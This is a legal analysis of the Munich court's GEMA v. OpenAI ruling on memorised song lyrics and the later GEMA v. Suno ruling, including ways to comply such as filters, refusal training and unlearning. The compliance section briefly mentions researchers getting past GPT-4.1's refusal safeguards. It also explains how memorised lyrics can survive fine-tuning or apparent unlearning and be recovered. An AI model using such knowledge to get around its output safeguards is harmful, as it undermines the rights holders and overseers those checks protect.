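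The test may not apply to lyrics. *Like Company* is about a special right of press publishers, and Gemini works differently from the agents that GEMA tested. It fetches articles from the web while preparing an answer, according to the court's press release, CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). Companies build live retrieval into a product deliberately, whereas OpenAI regards the repetition of training texts as a fault.

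OpenAI might lose under this test too, because plain questions easily produced the lyrics of well-known songs. But Szpunar's approach would give providers a reason to invest in prevention. Such efforts count for less under the Munich ruling, which holds providers liable for any recognisable lyric that a simple prompt produces.

### Quotation, pastiche and private copying

OpenAI also relied on exceptions that allow some uses of a work without permission. Under the quotation exception, a quotation must serve a purpose, such as explaining a statement, defending an opinion or engaging with the work. The court said that language models are structurally incapable of this because they cannot engage with a work intellectually.

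This is broader than it needed to be. A user might ask for an essay on how Herbert Grönemeyer writes about men, and a line from the song could support the essay's argument regardless of what happens inside the model. But GEMA's lawyers asked only for lyrics, and ChatGPT's answers did not discuss them, so the lyrics served no apparent purpose of quotation.

The court rejected the pastiche exception for a similar reason. The exception requires an artistic engagement with an existing work, and the court said that models have no personality to express. It added that GEMA's prompts had no artistic content either. The exception could still apply when a user asks for a parody or a collage, but the judges did not say whose artistic purpose would count if OpenAI makes the copy.

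The exception for private copying covers only natural persons who copy for private, non-commercial use. OpenAI's companies are legal persons, so they cannot rely on it themselves. The defence therefore depends on whether users make the copies, which is disputed. If they do, private individuals could invoke the exception, though GEMA pointed out that business customers could not. Even then, the exception would not justify making the lyrics available to the public.

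### Altered lyrics under the writers' names

GEMA also argued that the altered lyrics distorted the writers' works, and that OpenAI had accepted this by building randomness into ChatGPT. The court did not rule on these arguments because it had already forbidden the outputs on other grounds.

GEMA lost its claim over the false attributions because the court saw the answers as altered versions of the writers' own lyrics, not as other people's work. GEMA had compared the attributions to putting words in someone's mouth, which is a false statement of fact. The court relied instead on decisions of the Federal Court of Justice, including one from 1989 involving the painter Emil Nolde. The judges might have made an exception for serious consequences such as stigma or social exclusion, but they saw none.

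GEMA's argument was stronger than this suggests. ChatGPT's answer for "Männer" combined four real lines with text Grönemeyer never wrote. The court treated the whole answer as an altered version of his song, but a reader who believes the attribution will also take the invented text for his work.

The dismissal also depends on GEMA's success on whether the songs are recognisable in ChatGPT's answers. If the Higher Regional Court decided that an answer was sufficiently distant from the original, that answer would no longer be an altered version of the writer's song, and naming the writer would look much more like attributing someone else's text to them. A win for OpenAI on recognisability could therefore strengthen the dismissed claim, provided that the claim is still part of the appeal.

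## What the court ordered and whether OpenAI can comply

GEMA's two successful claims led to two separate bans. The first forbids OpenAI to reproduce the nine lyrics in language models without GEMA's consent, as it did in models 4 and 4o. The second forbids it to reproduce them or make them available in a chatbot's answers, even in altered form. Some measures would satisfy the second ban but not the first, so overturning only the first on appeal could still save OpenAI a lot of work.

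### The orders

For each breach of the bans, a court can fine OpenAI up to €250,000 or order its managers detained for up to six months. The fines go to the state, not to GEMA. German courts impose these penalties only if the company was at fault. They can also treat many similar acts as one breach, so a thousand answers containing the same chorus would not necessarily lead to a thousand fines.

The other orders concern information and money. The table shows the security GEMA must provide to enforce an order before the appeal ends.

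| Order | Security |
|---|---|
| Stop copying the lyrics in models | €200,000 |
| Stop using the lyrics in outputs | €200,000 |
| Disclose the extent of the use and the revenue | €40,000 |
| Pay damages | None set, because there is no amount to collect yet |
| Let GEMA publish the ruling at OpenAI's expense | €20,000 |
| Pay €4,620.70 plus interest for GEMA's warning letter | 110% of the amount enforced |
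| Pay 80% of the costs of the case | 110% of the amount enforced |

The disclosure must go back to the launch of ChatGPT for the American company and to 14 December 2023 for the Irish one. OpenAI has to state how often it infringed, how much of the lyrics it used and what it earned. It objected that it was unclear which revenue GEMA meant. LG München I answered that the word plainly covers all of OpenAI's revenue, but the order itself covers revenue from the infringing acts. That amount would be much smaller, since few people subscribe to ChatGPT to read song lyrics.

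GEMA needs these figures to calculate its damages. German law lets a copyright owner claim its own loss, the infringer's profit or a reasonable licence fee. The court has declared only that OpenAI must pay for past and future harm, so the parties will have to agree on the amount or have it decided in further proceedings.

GEMA may also publish the operative part of the ruling as a quarter-page notice in the weekend edition of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a national newspaper. The judges thought the case concerned every author whose work had gone into training a model. But GEMA cannot publish the notice until the ruling is final, so the €20,000 security for this order has no obvious use.

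The court examined only models 4 and 4o. Klos writes that the ruling applies only to those two, and that the parties disagreed at the hearing about whether newer versions also infringe. But a German injunction also covers later acts that are essentially the same. If model 5, which OpenAI introduced on 7 August 2025, has also memorised "Atemlos", GEMA could probably seek a fine without filing a new lawsuit, though it would have to prove the breach.

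Where the first ban applies is less clear. Hogan Lovells's case overview describes the ban as one on storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany. The order does not mention servers, but the court applied German copyright law, which protects works only in Germany. OpenAI might therefore argue that it could comply by moving the models from its German site to its other European sites.

The judgment does not discuss this possibility, which would not help with the second ban because people in Germany would still receive the lyrics. It might not help for long with the first ban either, since the other EU countries have the same reproduction right and GEMA or the writers could sue there.

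### Enforcement during the appeal

GEMA can enforce the orders separately. For example, it could provide €40,000 as security and demand only the disclosure. OpenAI does not risk a fine for breaching the bans until GEMA provides the security for them.

OpenAI wanted GEMA to provide far more security. It said a ban on copies in the models would force it to shut down its service in Germany, and it asked for security based on the profit it would lose in the roughly 18 months until the appeal hearing, plus the time the judges would need to reach a decision. The court refused to count more than six months of lost profit, because OpenAI had a duty to limit its losses and had itself said that training a new model takes six months.

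Even for those six months, the court found OpenAI's claim too vague. OpenAI had given only a flat percentage of its gross margin on subscriptions, had not shown whether it had deducted the costs it would save, and had offered no evidence. The judges based the security on GEMA's figures for the value of each claim.

GEMA does not appear to have enforced any of the orders, and it has good reason to wait. Under the German Code of Civil Procedure, a party that enforces a ruling before it is final must compensate the other side if a higher court overturns it, even if the enforcing party was not at fault. The security does not cap this liability. If OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Germany and then won the appeal, GEMA could face a claim for many times €200,000.

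Enforcing only the disclosure order would be much less risky for GEMA. The appeal was still pending on 31 July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil*. By then, the court had issued the bans more than eight months earlier, but OpenAI had probably faced no threat of a fine if it violated them.

### Why the court found OpenAI negligent

Whether OpenAI was at fault affects damages as well as fines. Without intent or negligence, it would owe no damages. It could also have relied on section 100 of the Copyright Act, which lets a blameless infringer pay compensation instead of stopping if stopping would cause it disproportionate harm. OpenAI asked for this option, which would have been very useful because the company says it cannot remove a text from a trained model.

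The court found that OpenAI had been at least negligent. Anyone who uses protected works must check carefully that they are entitled to, and the judges held that OpenAI had known since 2021 that its models memorised training data. The first study of training-data extraction, on GPT-2, appeared that year, when one of its authors worked for OpenAI's parent company.

Negligence only requires that a careful company could have foreseen the infringement, so OpenAI could have been negligent even if nobody had extracted these songs from GPT-2. OpenAI could also object that GPT-2 was a small early model, but larger models tend to memorise more. OpenAI tried to stop its models from repeating training texts, which also shows that it expected them to do so. ChatGPT launched in November 2022, so the entire period for which GEMA claims damages falls after the first study.

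OpenAI also said it had been mistaken about the law. The judges agreed that the law was unsettled but did not excuse OpenAI. A mistake of law is an excuse only if a careful person had no reason to expect the courts to disagree, and someone who takes an ordinary risk of losing in court is not excused. OpenAI had not claimed that it sought legal advice.

This standard is strict but sensible. If an open legal question were a sufficient excuse, the first company to use a new technology could copy for free until a supreme court ruled. The finding may have less financial effect than it seems, because GEMA also claimed unjust enrichment as a fallback. That claim does not require fault and could still bring GEMA a reasonable licence fee.

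### Whether the bans are proportionate

OpenAI argued that the bans would do far more harm than the infringements. It said the order's scope was so uncertain that it might have to withdraw from Germany, although song lyrics are a minor part of what people use ChatGPT for. It pointed to the chatbot's uses in education, science and research, and added that anyone can already read the lyrics for free on other websites. If it lost, it wanted at least six months to adapt.

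The court left open whether a copyright injunction can ever fail because it is disproportionate. German patent law expressly allows this. The Copyright Act has a similar rule for claims to have copies destroyed or recalled, but not for injunctions. The judges thought OpenAI's objection would fail in any case, because an injunction always causes hardship and OpenAI had not shown any special hardship.

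The judges said that the interests of third parties, such as the public, count only indirectly, and that other companies could still offer models that are licensed or do not infringe. OpenAI could take a licence too. The judges also rejected the argument about free lyrics websites, since one unauthorised use does not permit another.

The court refused the six months because OpenAI had known about the infringements since GEMA's warning letter of 6 November 2024. More than a year had passed, which by OpenAI's own estimate was enough time to train a new model twice.

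Some of this is too optimistic. The judges did not identify a competing model free of memorised lyrics, and the research on books suggests that large models like this are rare. Training a new model would not necessarily solve the problem either, because both sides accepted that no known method fully prevents memorisation.

But the bans cover only nine songs. OpenAI has had their titles and full text since at least the start of the lawsuit, and looking for nine known texts in the training data is much easier than preventing memorisation in general. OpenAI would therefore find it hard to show that the bans force it to withdraw from Germany. Its argument would be much stronger against a ban covering GEMA's whole repertoire, but GEMA did not ask for one.

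### Filters and refusals

OpenAI has several ways to comply, which differ mainly in whether they change the model.

| Measure | Copies in the model | Lyrics in the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter | No effect | Blocks most of them |
| Training the model to refuse | Probably remain | Blocks most plain requests |
| Removing duplicates and retraining | Less likely | Less likely |
| Removing the lyrics and retraining | Largely gone | Largely gone, unless ChatGPT finds them online |
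| Unlearning | Uncertain | Less likely |
| Licence | Permitted | Permitted |

An output filter is a separate program that compares the chatbot's answer with a list of protected texts and blocks the answer if too many words match. The list for nine songs is tiny, but deciding how many matching words are too many is difficult.

A filter that blocks any run of 20 matching words would have caught the passages from "Über den Wolken", "Es schneit" and "36 Grad", but not the 15 words from "Männer". A limit of ten words would catch those too, but it might also block a student's essay that quotes two lines of a song. The second ban also covers altered lyrics, and a filter that looks only for exact matches misses a line with one wrong word. The filter therefore has to look for near matches, which means more false alarms.

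Developers can also train the model itself to refuse, with the kind of adjustments OpenAI makes after the main training. This helps but can fail, as it did when Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues got past GPT-4.1's safeguards.

An imperfect safeguard might be enough to comply with the second ban. The court suggested that responsibility could pass to a user who provokes an output, and OpenAI can be fined only if it is at fault. It would therefore have a good defence if it reliably blocked plain questions about the nine songs, even if an expert occasionally got a verse out of the chatbot.

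Neither measure satisfies the first ban. A filter doesn't change the model's parameters, and refusal training changes some of them but can leave the text in the model. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* found that GPT-4o and other models produced long passages from books after extra training on novels. Under the court's test, a model can contain a copy even if reading it takes special knowledge, so lyrics that ChatGPT refuses to return could still be illegal copies.

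GEMA would have trouble proving this, though. It won by asking simple questions, and a filter would block the answers. GEMA might get further with token probabilities from OpenAI's programming interface, if OpenAI still offers them for the model in question. So in practice, a good filter could protect OpenAI from fines under both bans even if OpenAI complied with only one.

### Changing the training data

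GEMA suggested that OpenAI train a model on data with duplicates effectively removed. A model is less likely to memorize a lyric if the lyric appears once in its training data than if it appears there on hundreds of websites.

Software can easily remove exact duplicates by calculating a short code for each document and deleting documents with the same code. This works poorly for lyrics, because one website prints guitar chords between the lines, another has a typing error and a third gives only the chorus. The software must instead look for passages that share many short sequences of words and remove just those passages, since two pages with the same song may have nothing else in common.

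OpenAI could delete every copy of these nine songs that it finds in its training data. Cooper and colleagues' tests on books suggest that this would work well for long passages, because models reproduced little more than famous quotations from books missing from their training data.

The exception for famous quotations could be a problem for OpenAI. People quote the chorus of a well-known song in forum posts, headlines and birthday messages, and a search for the full lyrics may miss these fragments. The phrase "in whole or in part" could cover them if they are long enough to be protected. OpenAI would have to test the new model on short passages as well.

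Changing the training data also doesn't remove lyrics from a model that OpenAI has already trained. OpenAI has to train a new model and retire the old one. Even then, a chatbot with web search could find the lyrics on a website and copy them into its answer, so OpenAI would still need a filter.

The method is feasible for nine songs but gets harder as the list grows. GEMA represents more than 100,000 music creators. To keep all their lyrics out of its data, OpenAI would need a complete and current collection of them, and it would have to repeat the search for every new model. Rights holders in other countries could make the same demand.

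### Making a model forget

Unlearning would avoid most of this work if it were reliable. Developers would adjust the finished model's parameters until it no longer produced a given text. One approach reverses ordinary training by lowering the probability the model assigns to each correct next token in the lyric. Further training on other texts is meant to preserve the model's general abilities.

OpenAI says this is not yet possible. By its account, every parameter reflects the whole training dataset. If so, changing the parameters that help to produce "Junge" can also damage the model's other knowledge, and a smaller change may hide the lyric without removing it.

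A calculation shows how misleading a simple test can be. Suppose a model gives each correct token in a verse of 100 tokens a probability of 99%. It returns the verse without a mistake in 37% of attempts. Unlearning then reduces each probability to 80%. If the software picks tokens according to their probabilities, the chance of a perfect verse falls to:

0.8¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1 in 5 billion

The correct token is still the most probable one at every step, even though someone who asks the chatbot a few hundred times will conclude that the verse has gone. If the user sets the temperature to 0, the software always picks the most probable token, so the model returns the whole verse every time. The court recorded that advanced users can change this setting through OpenAI's programming interface.

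Unlearning would therefore satisfy the first ban only if nobody could recover the lyrics by such means. To show this, OpenAI would have to compare the token probabilities the model assigns to the lyrics with those it assigns to similar songs it was not trained on. This test is demanding, but easier than proving that no trace of the lyrics remains, which copyright law should not require.

OpenAI's position on unlearning supports its claim that the bans are hard to obey, but it also makes the copies look permanent. That is difficult to reconcile with the text and data mining exception, which limits how long copies may be kept.

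### GEMA's licensing model and other deals

The bans apply only to use without GEMA's consent, so a licence is the only way for OpenAI to comply with both without changing its models. Klos thinks OpenAI would probably have to accept one if the ruling stands, and considers the likely commercial effect on the company manageable.

GEMA introduced a licensing model for generative AI in September 2024, the first by any collecting society according to GEMA's *Two components*. The provider pays 30% of the net income from its AI model or system, and a second component is a share of what the generated music later earns. GEMA's *AI and music* argues that a single payment for training data is not enough, because AI music keeps competing with the songs used to train the model.

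The European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body that follows media law, says the same demand is for fees covering training, outputs and what users do with the outputs.

These terms suit a company that sells AI music, but they would be hard to justify for ChatGPT, because lyrics are a tiny part of the service and the fee would be 30% of all net income. OpenAI called the terms unreasonable and said GEMA had sued only to impose them. It argued that a collecting society has no real interest in stopping anyone from using the songs it represents, because the law obliges it to grant licences on reasonable terms.

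LG München I rejected this accusation in paragraph 224. GEMA had explained that its licensing model covers songs, not these lyrics on their own, and that it had not offered OpenAI a licence on any particular model. The judges added that a collecting society may also want to stop people who use its members' works without paying.

That answer also weakens the judges' point that OpenAI could avoid the ban by taking a licence, because GEMA had no published terms for the licence OpenAI would need. Still, GEMA had held the exclusive AI rights in the lyrics since the end of 2024 and could have negotiated. Under German law, a user who disputes a collecting society's fee counts as licensed during the dispute if they pay the undisputed part and either deposit the rest or pay it under reservation. OpenAI might have been able to use this rule once GEMA had named a price.

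Recent deals give only a rough idea of what such a licence could look like. Universal Music made a deal with the music generator Udio in October 2025, and Warner Music made deals with Udio and Suno the following month. Under some music licences, users can make music on the platform but are not supposed to take it elsewhere. Music generators may also need rights in recordings, compositions, lyrics and singers' voices, whereas a chatbot that returns lyrics needs only the rights in the text.

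OpenAI's agreements with news publishers are closer in this respect. In 2025 it signed deals with the Guardian and the *Washington Post* that let ChatGPT show extracts or quotations from their articles, so it is evidently willing to pay to show texts in its answers. A news publisher can license its own articles in one contract, but the rights in song lyrics are spread over many writers and publishers, so a collecting society would be useful to both OpenAI and the rights holders.

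The German market for AI licences is still small. VG WORT, the collecting society for authors and publishers of texts, says it knows of only occasional licences between individual rights holders and AI providers. Its own general licence for companies covers some internal AI uses, but not a public chatbot.

A licence for the nine lyrics would also leave the problem of invented verses unsolved. The writers keep their personal rights as authors, so permission to show "Männer" does not automatically allow ChatGPT to present made-up lines as Grönemeyer's. GEMA lost its separate claim about the writers' names partly because OpenAI was not allowed to use the altered lyrics at all. If a licence allowed OpenAI to use them, that reason would no longer apply, and OpenAI would need either accurate lyrics or an agreement on how to label the altered ones.

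## The same court's ruling against the music generator Suno

Less than nine months after the OpenAI ruling, the same chamber of the Regional Court decided GEMA's case against Suno, an American company whose software generates complete songs, with singing and instruments, from a written request. GEMA filed its claim on 21 January 2025. The court heard the case on 9 March 2026 and ruled on 31 July. It applied most of its reasoning about lyrics to music (LG München I, 2026). It also forbade Suno to copy the songs for training in the United States, an order that had no counterpart in the OpenAI case.

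### Six songs and 338 prompts

The case is about the music of "Atemlos durch die Nacht", "Daddy Cool", "Rasputin", "Big in Japan", "Forever Young" and the chorus of Lou Bega's "Mambo No. 5". GEMA claimed rights only in the compositions, not in the lyrics or the original recordings. The lyrics of "Atemlos durch die Nacht" were also part of the OpenAI case.

GEMA's staff and lawyers pasted the original lyrics into Suno and added the title and a style, such as "Disco, late 70s", but gave no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm. Suno argued that the lyrics practically dictated the result, since their syllables and stresses determine the rhythm and the shape of the melody. The judges replied that the same lyrics can be sung as a slow ballad or a fast dance song, and that lyrics don't determine the notes or chords. Their reply is convincing because the lyrics identified the song GEMA wanted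 but did not contain its tune.

GEMA entered the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos", 124 times for "Big in Japan" and between 4 and 14 times for each of the other songs. For each song, it gave the court the recording that showed the infringement most clearly. The judges said that repeating an unchanged prompt does not steer the model.

Making many attempts lets the tester pick the best match, but this can't explain the results. If a melody has 30 notes and the model chooses each from three plausible ones, there are 3³⁰, or about 200 trillion, possible melodies, so 176 attempts would almost never produce the right one by chance. The number of attempts is better evidence of how easily an ordinary user could get the song, and GEMA later lost part of its claim because of this.

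The judges played all the originals and generated recordings in court and studied the scores and both sides' expert reports. They refused to appoint their own expert because they considered themselves average listeners. Suno's "Atemlos" had the same key, tempo and four-part structure as the original, and almost the same chorus melody. Its "Daddy Cool" changed several notes and chords and replaced the guitar with a keyboard, but kept the question-and-answer pattern between verse and chorus, which the court considered especially creative.

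The court used the same recognisability test as in the OpenAI case. The EU Court of Justice had since confirmed that test in its *Mio* ruling of 4 December 2025, which makes this part of the OpenAI ruling more likely to survive the appeal too.

### What the court ordered and refused

| What Suno did | Where | Right infringed | Position in the OpenAI case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied the songs for training | United States | Reproduction, under US law | Not in dispute |
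| Kept the songs in its models | Germany | Reproduction | Same finding for lyrics |
| Offered the models to users | Germany | Communication to the public | No separate finding |
| Returned altered versions of the songs | Germany | Reproduction and communication to the public | Reproduction and making available |

Suno risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach of the four bans. GEMA can enforce each ban before the ruling is final if it provides €150,000 as security. Suno must also pay all the costs of the case, disclose its revenue from the infringements and pay damages. The disclosure and damages orders leave out "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young", because one of their three writers had not signed GEMA's special agreement. Under German law, a single co-writer can demand that an infringement stop.

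The court rejected GEMA's claim under the right of making available, reasoning that a user who may need 176 attempts can't call up a song at a time of their choosing. GEMA claimed to have received other infringing versions of these songs but had not submitted them. The court accepted GEMA's fallback argument and found an infringement of the broader right of communication to the public. CMS is therefore wrong to report that the outputs infringed the making-available right.

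The Suno ruling helps OpenAI most by requiring proof that users could reach the songs with every prompt. In the OpenAI case, the court had considered the differences between answers too small to matter. But GEMA submitted further outputs for all nine lyrics in that case, so the evidence is better than in the Suno case.

The separate ban on offering the models is new. GEMA argued that Suno gives the public access to the songs inside a model just by providing the model. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports that the court agreed. Users can only hear the songs in the outputs, so it is unclear what this ban adds. It could matter if a company filtered the outputs, because the company would still be offering a model that contains the songs.

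Suno kept its models on servers in Germany so that they would respond quickly to German users. After the hearing, it told the court that it no longer kept them there. The judges disregarded this statement because it came too late, and added that the change could not replace a binding promise to stop. OpenAI would probably get the same answer if it moved its models out of Germany and argued that the ban was no longer needed.

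### The recordings from YouTube

Neither side disputed that Suno had trained on millions of complete recordings, including the six songs, or that it had taken the songs from YouTube by stream ripping, which means saving a stream as a permanent file. According to GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators*, Suno had admitted before the lawsuit that it trained on GEMA's repertoire without paying.

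To do this, Suno had to get around YouTube's "rolling cipher". Each video has a visible address for the web page and a hidden one for the file. YouTube generates the hidden address with an algorithm that it changes frequently, which makes downloading harder.

The text and data mining exception applies only to works that the user can access lawfully, so the cipher gave the court another reason not to apply it. The judges accepted that anyone may listen to the songs on YouTube, but said that Suno had unlawfully obtained access for downloading. They counted the cipher as effective protection even though Suno had defeated it, because a measure nobody could defeat would not need legal protection.

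Suno argued, in connection with US law, that the cipher controls copying, not access. This objection is also somewhat persuasive under the EU exception, because a song that anyone can stream is accessible in the ordinary sense. But mining requires a file, and YouTube had tried to prevent people from getting one, so the court's reading is reasonable, though not the only possible one.

This argument could affect developers whose models have memorised nothing, because they too need lawful access to use the exception. It is less relevant to OpenAI, since the court made no finding that OpenAI had bypassed technical protection to get the lyrics.

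### How a Munich court came to judge copying in America

German copyright law does not apply to copying in the United States. GEMA added its claim about Suno's training in the United States in October 2025, nine months after filing the lawsuit, and Suno objected that a German court had no jurisdiction over it.

The court relied on section 131 of the German Collecting Societies Act, which applies when different courts have jurisdiction over a collecting society's claims against the same infringer. The society may then bring all the claims in one of those courts. When lawmakers designed the rule in the 1960s, their example was an event organiser who infringes music rights in one town after another. German courts often use rules about local jurisdiction to decide international jurisdiction too. The judges did so here, which allowed GEMA to add claims about copying in the United States to its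 claims about Germany.

The judges also found a sufficient link to Germany, because GEMA is based there, most of the writers are German and the acts in the two countries are closely connected. According to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany*, only collecting societies can use this route, not individual songwriters.

This is one of the more vulnerable parts of the ruling. The rule presupposes that several courts have jurisdiction under the same section, and a German statute can't give jurisdiction to a court in California. The judges answered that the wording does not require every infringement to occur in Germany. That is true, but lawmakers may have left out foreign infringements because they were thinking only of German towns.

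The court had to apply American law once it accepted the claim, because courts decide copyright claims under the law of the country for which the claimant seeks protection. Suno relied on fair use, a US doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user copied, and the effect on the market.

According to PPC Land, the judges decided all four points in GEMA's favour. They thought Suno's model generates copies of the works instead of creating something new. The songs are highly creative, Suno had copied complete recordings, and its outputs can replace the originals in the market for popular music.

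Suno cited two American rulings that treated AI training as fair use, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. The Munich judges distinguished both because neither case involved outputs that infringed the plaintiffs' books, whereas GEMA had shown recognisable versions of its songs. This difference is real, and it limits the ruling. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* accurately states the court's conclusion that training without a licence infringes if the model reproduces the works in response to relatively simple prompts. GEMA's broader statement that AI providers need its licence even under US law omits this condition.

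The court's argument about market harm is weaker. Suno had 2.21 million visitors in October 2024, and the judges thought the effect on the market would be significant even if only one prompt in 176 produced a substantially similar song. At one prompt per visitor, that would be about 12,600 songs a month. But GEMA's figure comes from people who entered the lyrics of "Atemlos", and most visitors presumably enter something else. The calculation only works if GEMA is right that users often paste in the lyrics of existing songs, which Suno denied.

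GEMA may also have trouble enforcing the American part of the order. The judges acknowledged that a country can enforce rulings only in its own territory, or in another country with that country's consent. A German court can fine Suno, but GEMA would need the help of American courts to enforce the ruling in the United States.

The ban on training rests on US law and covers only copying in the United States, so it doesn't show that such copying would be illegal in Germany. The court repeated that the text and data mining exception covers copies made to prepare a training dataset. It also repeated its broader statement about what follows if nobody can prevent memorisation.

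### Whether the second ruling answers the critics

Much of the German part resembles the OpenAI ruling. The judges again inferred memorisation from the outputs, compared the model to MP3 and JPEG files and refused to ask the EU Court of Justice for guidance. This time the defendant had requested a preliminary reference. Their reasons for excluding copies in the model from the exception repeat passages of the OpenAI ruling almost word for word.

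The court did repair one weakness in its OpenAI ruling. It had defined memorisation there as the complete incorporation of training data, although some answers contained only parts of a song. It now explained that "complete" means the model has taken over at least some of a work's content, and not just information about the work. The term does not refer to how much of the work was taken over. This definition fits partial memorisation much better, and GEMA can use it to defend the findings on songs such as "Männer".

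The technical evidence is also more detailed. Suno combines a transformer, the type of model behind ChatGPT, with a diffusion model. A diffusion model learns to tell noise from music by training on recordings with added artificial noise. To produce a song, the software repeatedly estimates the noise in a signal and removes part of it until little is left.

Before training, Suno's software splits the recordings into pieces of about 10 to 50 milliseconds and records features such as volume and timbre, deliberately discarding some detail. It is therefore hard to imagine that the model contains an exact copy of a recording. The judges did not require an exact copy, because the missing detail is hard for people to hear.

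They also cited *Bob's Confetti* (2025), a study by Roh and colleagues, who gave Suno nonsense lyrics that imitated the sound, rhymes and rhythm of real ones. The model often returned music very close to the original songs. This suggests that it had learned to associate particular sound patterns with particular songs.

Suno itself described something similar. It said that if the training data contain several versions of a work, the model links the title, genre or lyrics more strongly to the music's key, rhythm and other features, so a prompt with unusual lyrics leads to similar music. Suno presented this as ordinary statistical learning, but it also explains well how a model could memorise a song.

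The court answered critics less fully on the law. Suno argued, like OpenAI, that a copy must be a precisely identifiable object. The judges again replied that this requirement applies to works, not copies, and remarked that the case was about music, not the taste of spreadable cheese. They maintained that the model does contain such an object, but still did not say what it is. They added that someone with full access to the parameters could retrieve the songs repeatedly, but cited no test in which anyone had done so.

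The court also refused to appoint an expert on whether the model had memorised the songs because, in its view, Suno had not engaged enough with GEMA's studies or offered a plausible alternative explanation for the outputs. That may be right, but anyone who doubted the court's inference in the OpenAI case may doubt it here too, because although it is better supported, no independent expert examined the model.

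Suno also argued that developers need no licence if they adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, as the EU's AI Act requires. The judges answered that the Act leaves copyright law unchanged and is meant to help right holders enforce their rights. They noted that the accompanying code of practice expressly states that following it does not amount to complying with copyright law.

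### What it means for OpenAI's appeal

The Suno ruling does not bind the Higher Regional Court. It shows that the chamber stands by its view after hearing another company's objections, but agreement from a different court would carry more weight. The ruling's factual findings are also about a different kind of model, trained on recordings, so they can't prove that OpenAI's models memorised any lyrics.

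The ruling was also not final when the court issued it. A party has one month to appeal after receiving the full written judgment, which was already circulating in early August 2026. It is unclear whether Suno or GEMA has appealed.

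## How the appeal will be decided

OpenAI says it is appealing because the ruling misunderstands how its models work. GEMA answered the same criticism in the Regional Court by arguing that a trained model is a fixed function that consistently outputs the memorised lyrics. German courts do not publish the parties' pleadings, so it is unclear which of its earlier arguments OpenAI has kept. It could easily have dropped the weak ones, such as its claim to be a research organisation.

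After receiving the full judgment, an appellant in Germany has one month to file the appeal and two months to file the written grounds. The presiding judge can extend the second deadline by a month, or longer if the other side agrees. The April 2026 date in some accounts of the appeal might therefore be when OpenAI filed its grounds, but this is a guess.

No hearing, stay or ruling had been reported by early December 2026. OpenAI had told the Regional Court to expect the appeal hearing in about 18 months, which would be around May 2027.

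### What the appeal judges can re-examine

Under the German Code of Civil Procedure, the Higher Regional Court decides every legal question afresh. It must accept the Regional Court's findings of fact unless there are concrete reasons to doubt that an important finding is correct or complete. For such doubt, the Federal Court of Justice requires only some probability that new evidence would lead to a different finding, and that probability can be below 50%.

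OpenAI's complaint about how the models work is partly about facts and partly about law, so the judges will have to take it apart.

| OpenAI's objection | Type of question | What the appeal judges can do |
|---|---|---|
| GEMA's prompts provoked the answers, and the models had not memorised the lyrics | Fact | Reopen it if there are concrete doubts |
| No identifiable part of the model holds a lyric | Fact | Leave it open if the law does not require such a part |
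| A copy requires identifiable data | Law | Decide afresh |
| The mining exception covers copies left in the model | Law | Decide afresh |
| The user makes the copy in the output | Law, applied to mostly agreed facts | Decide afresh |
| The lines from "Männer" are too ordinary for protection | Mostly law | Compare the texts themselves |
| The bans would force OpenAI out of Germany | Fact and law | Reassess the argument, but accept new evidence only within limits |

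OpenAI has a good chance of reopening some of the facts. The Regional Court's published reasons do not show which model gave which answer, although the first ban covers both models. The court also inferred whole songs from partial ones. OpenAI can point to these gaps in particular findings without having to show that language models never memorise.

A party can introduce new evidence on appeal only if the lower court overlooked the point or thought it irrelevant, if a procedural error kept the evidence out, or if the party was not negligent in failing to present it earlier. OpenAI has had its models' parameters all along, so it would struggle to explain why it had not already measured the probabilities its models assign to the nine lyrics.

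But the Regional Court held that the exact mechanism of memorisation does not matter. If the appeal judges decide that it does, they may have to let both sides submit evidence about it, at least if a party left that evidence out because of the lower court's view. Whatever the judges decide on this point, the parties can introduce new facts that both sides accept and facts that arose after the first hearing.

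GEMA faces the same limits. It might want to add the comparison missing from its first case by asking the models the same questions about songs they had never seen, but it would have to explain why it did not do this in 2024.

The appeal judges can also change only the parts of the ruling that the parties have challenged. GEMA lost its claim about the writers' names, and it could revive that claim with its own appeal or by joining OpenAI's. If it did neither, the court can't add a third ban, even if it finds the Regional Court's reasons for rejecting the claim unconvincing.

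### Where an expert could matter

The Regional Court decided the technical questions without a court-appointed expert. German judges may do this if they have the necessary knowledge themselves, but they can't ignore properly offered expert evidence on a disputed fact that affects the result. If OpenAI offered such evidence and can show that the court wrongly ignored it, that alone could justify reopening the finding.

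An expert would be most useful for testing the models directly. With access to the parameters, the expert could calculate the probability that the models would produce each lyric given only its title, then do the same for comparable songs released after training. A large difference would be much stronger evidence of memorisation than screenshots. Running the same test verse by verse would show whether the models had memorised the parts of "Männer" where ChatGPT made up words.

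The expert could also measure how often plain questions return the lyrics, which matters for whether OpenAI made them available to the public. To help the court judge whether the bans are proportionate, the expert could assess whether OpenAI can remove nine songs from a trained model without badly damaging it.

OpenAI would have to cooperate, because only it has the parameters. If it refused without good reason, the judges could count the refusal against it. It would also need to have kept the versions of models 4 and 4o that GEMA's lawyers tested, because a later version with different parameters would prove much less.

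The judges, not an expert, must decide whether a memorised lyric is legally a copy. If they agree with the Regional Court that reproducible lyrics are enough to establish a copy, and find the screenshots convincing, they could rule without an expert. I expect OpenAI to press for one anyway, because a detailed inquiry into how the models work would help its case.

### Asking the EU Court of Justice

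The reproduction right and the mining exception both come from EU directives, so the EU Court of Justice, rather than the Munich judges, has the final say on what they mean. Any national court may send it a question, known as a preliminary reference, if it needs the answer to decide its case. A court whose decisions nobody can appeal must do so unless the question is irrelevant to the result, the EU Court of Justice has already answered it, or the answer is so obvious that it leaves no reasonable doubt.

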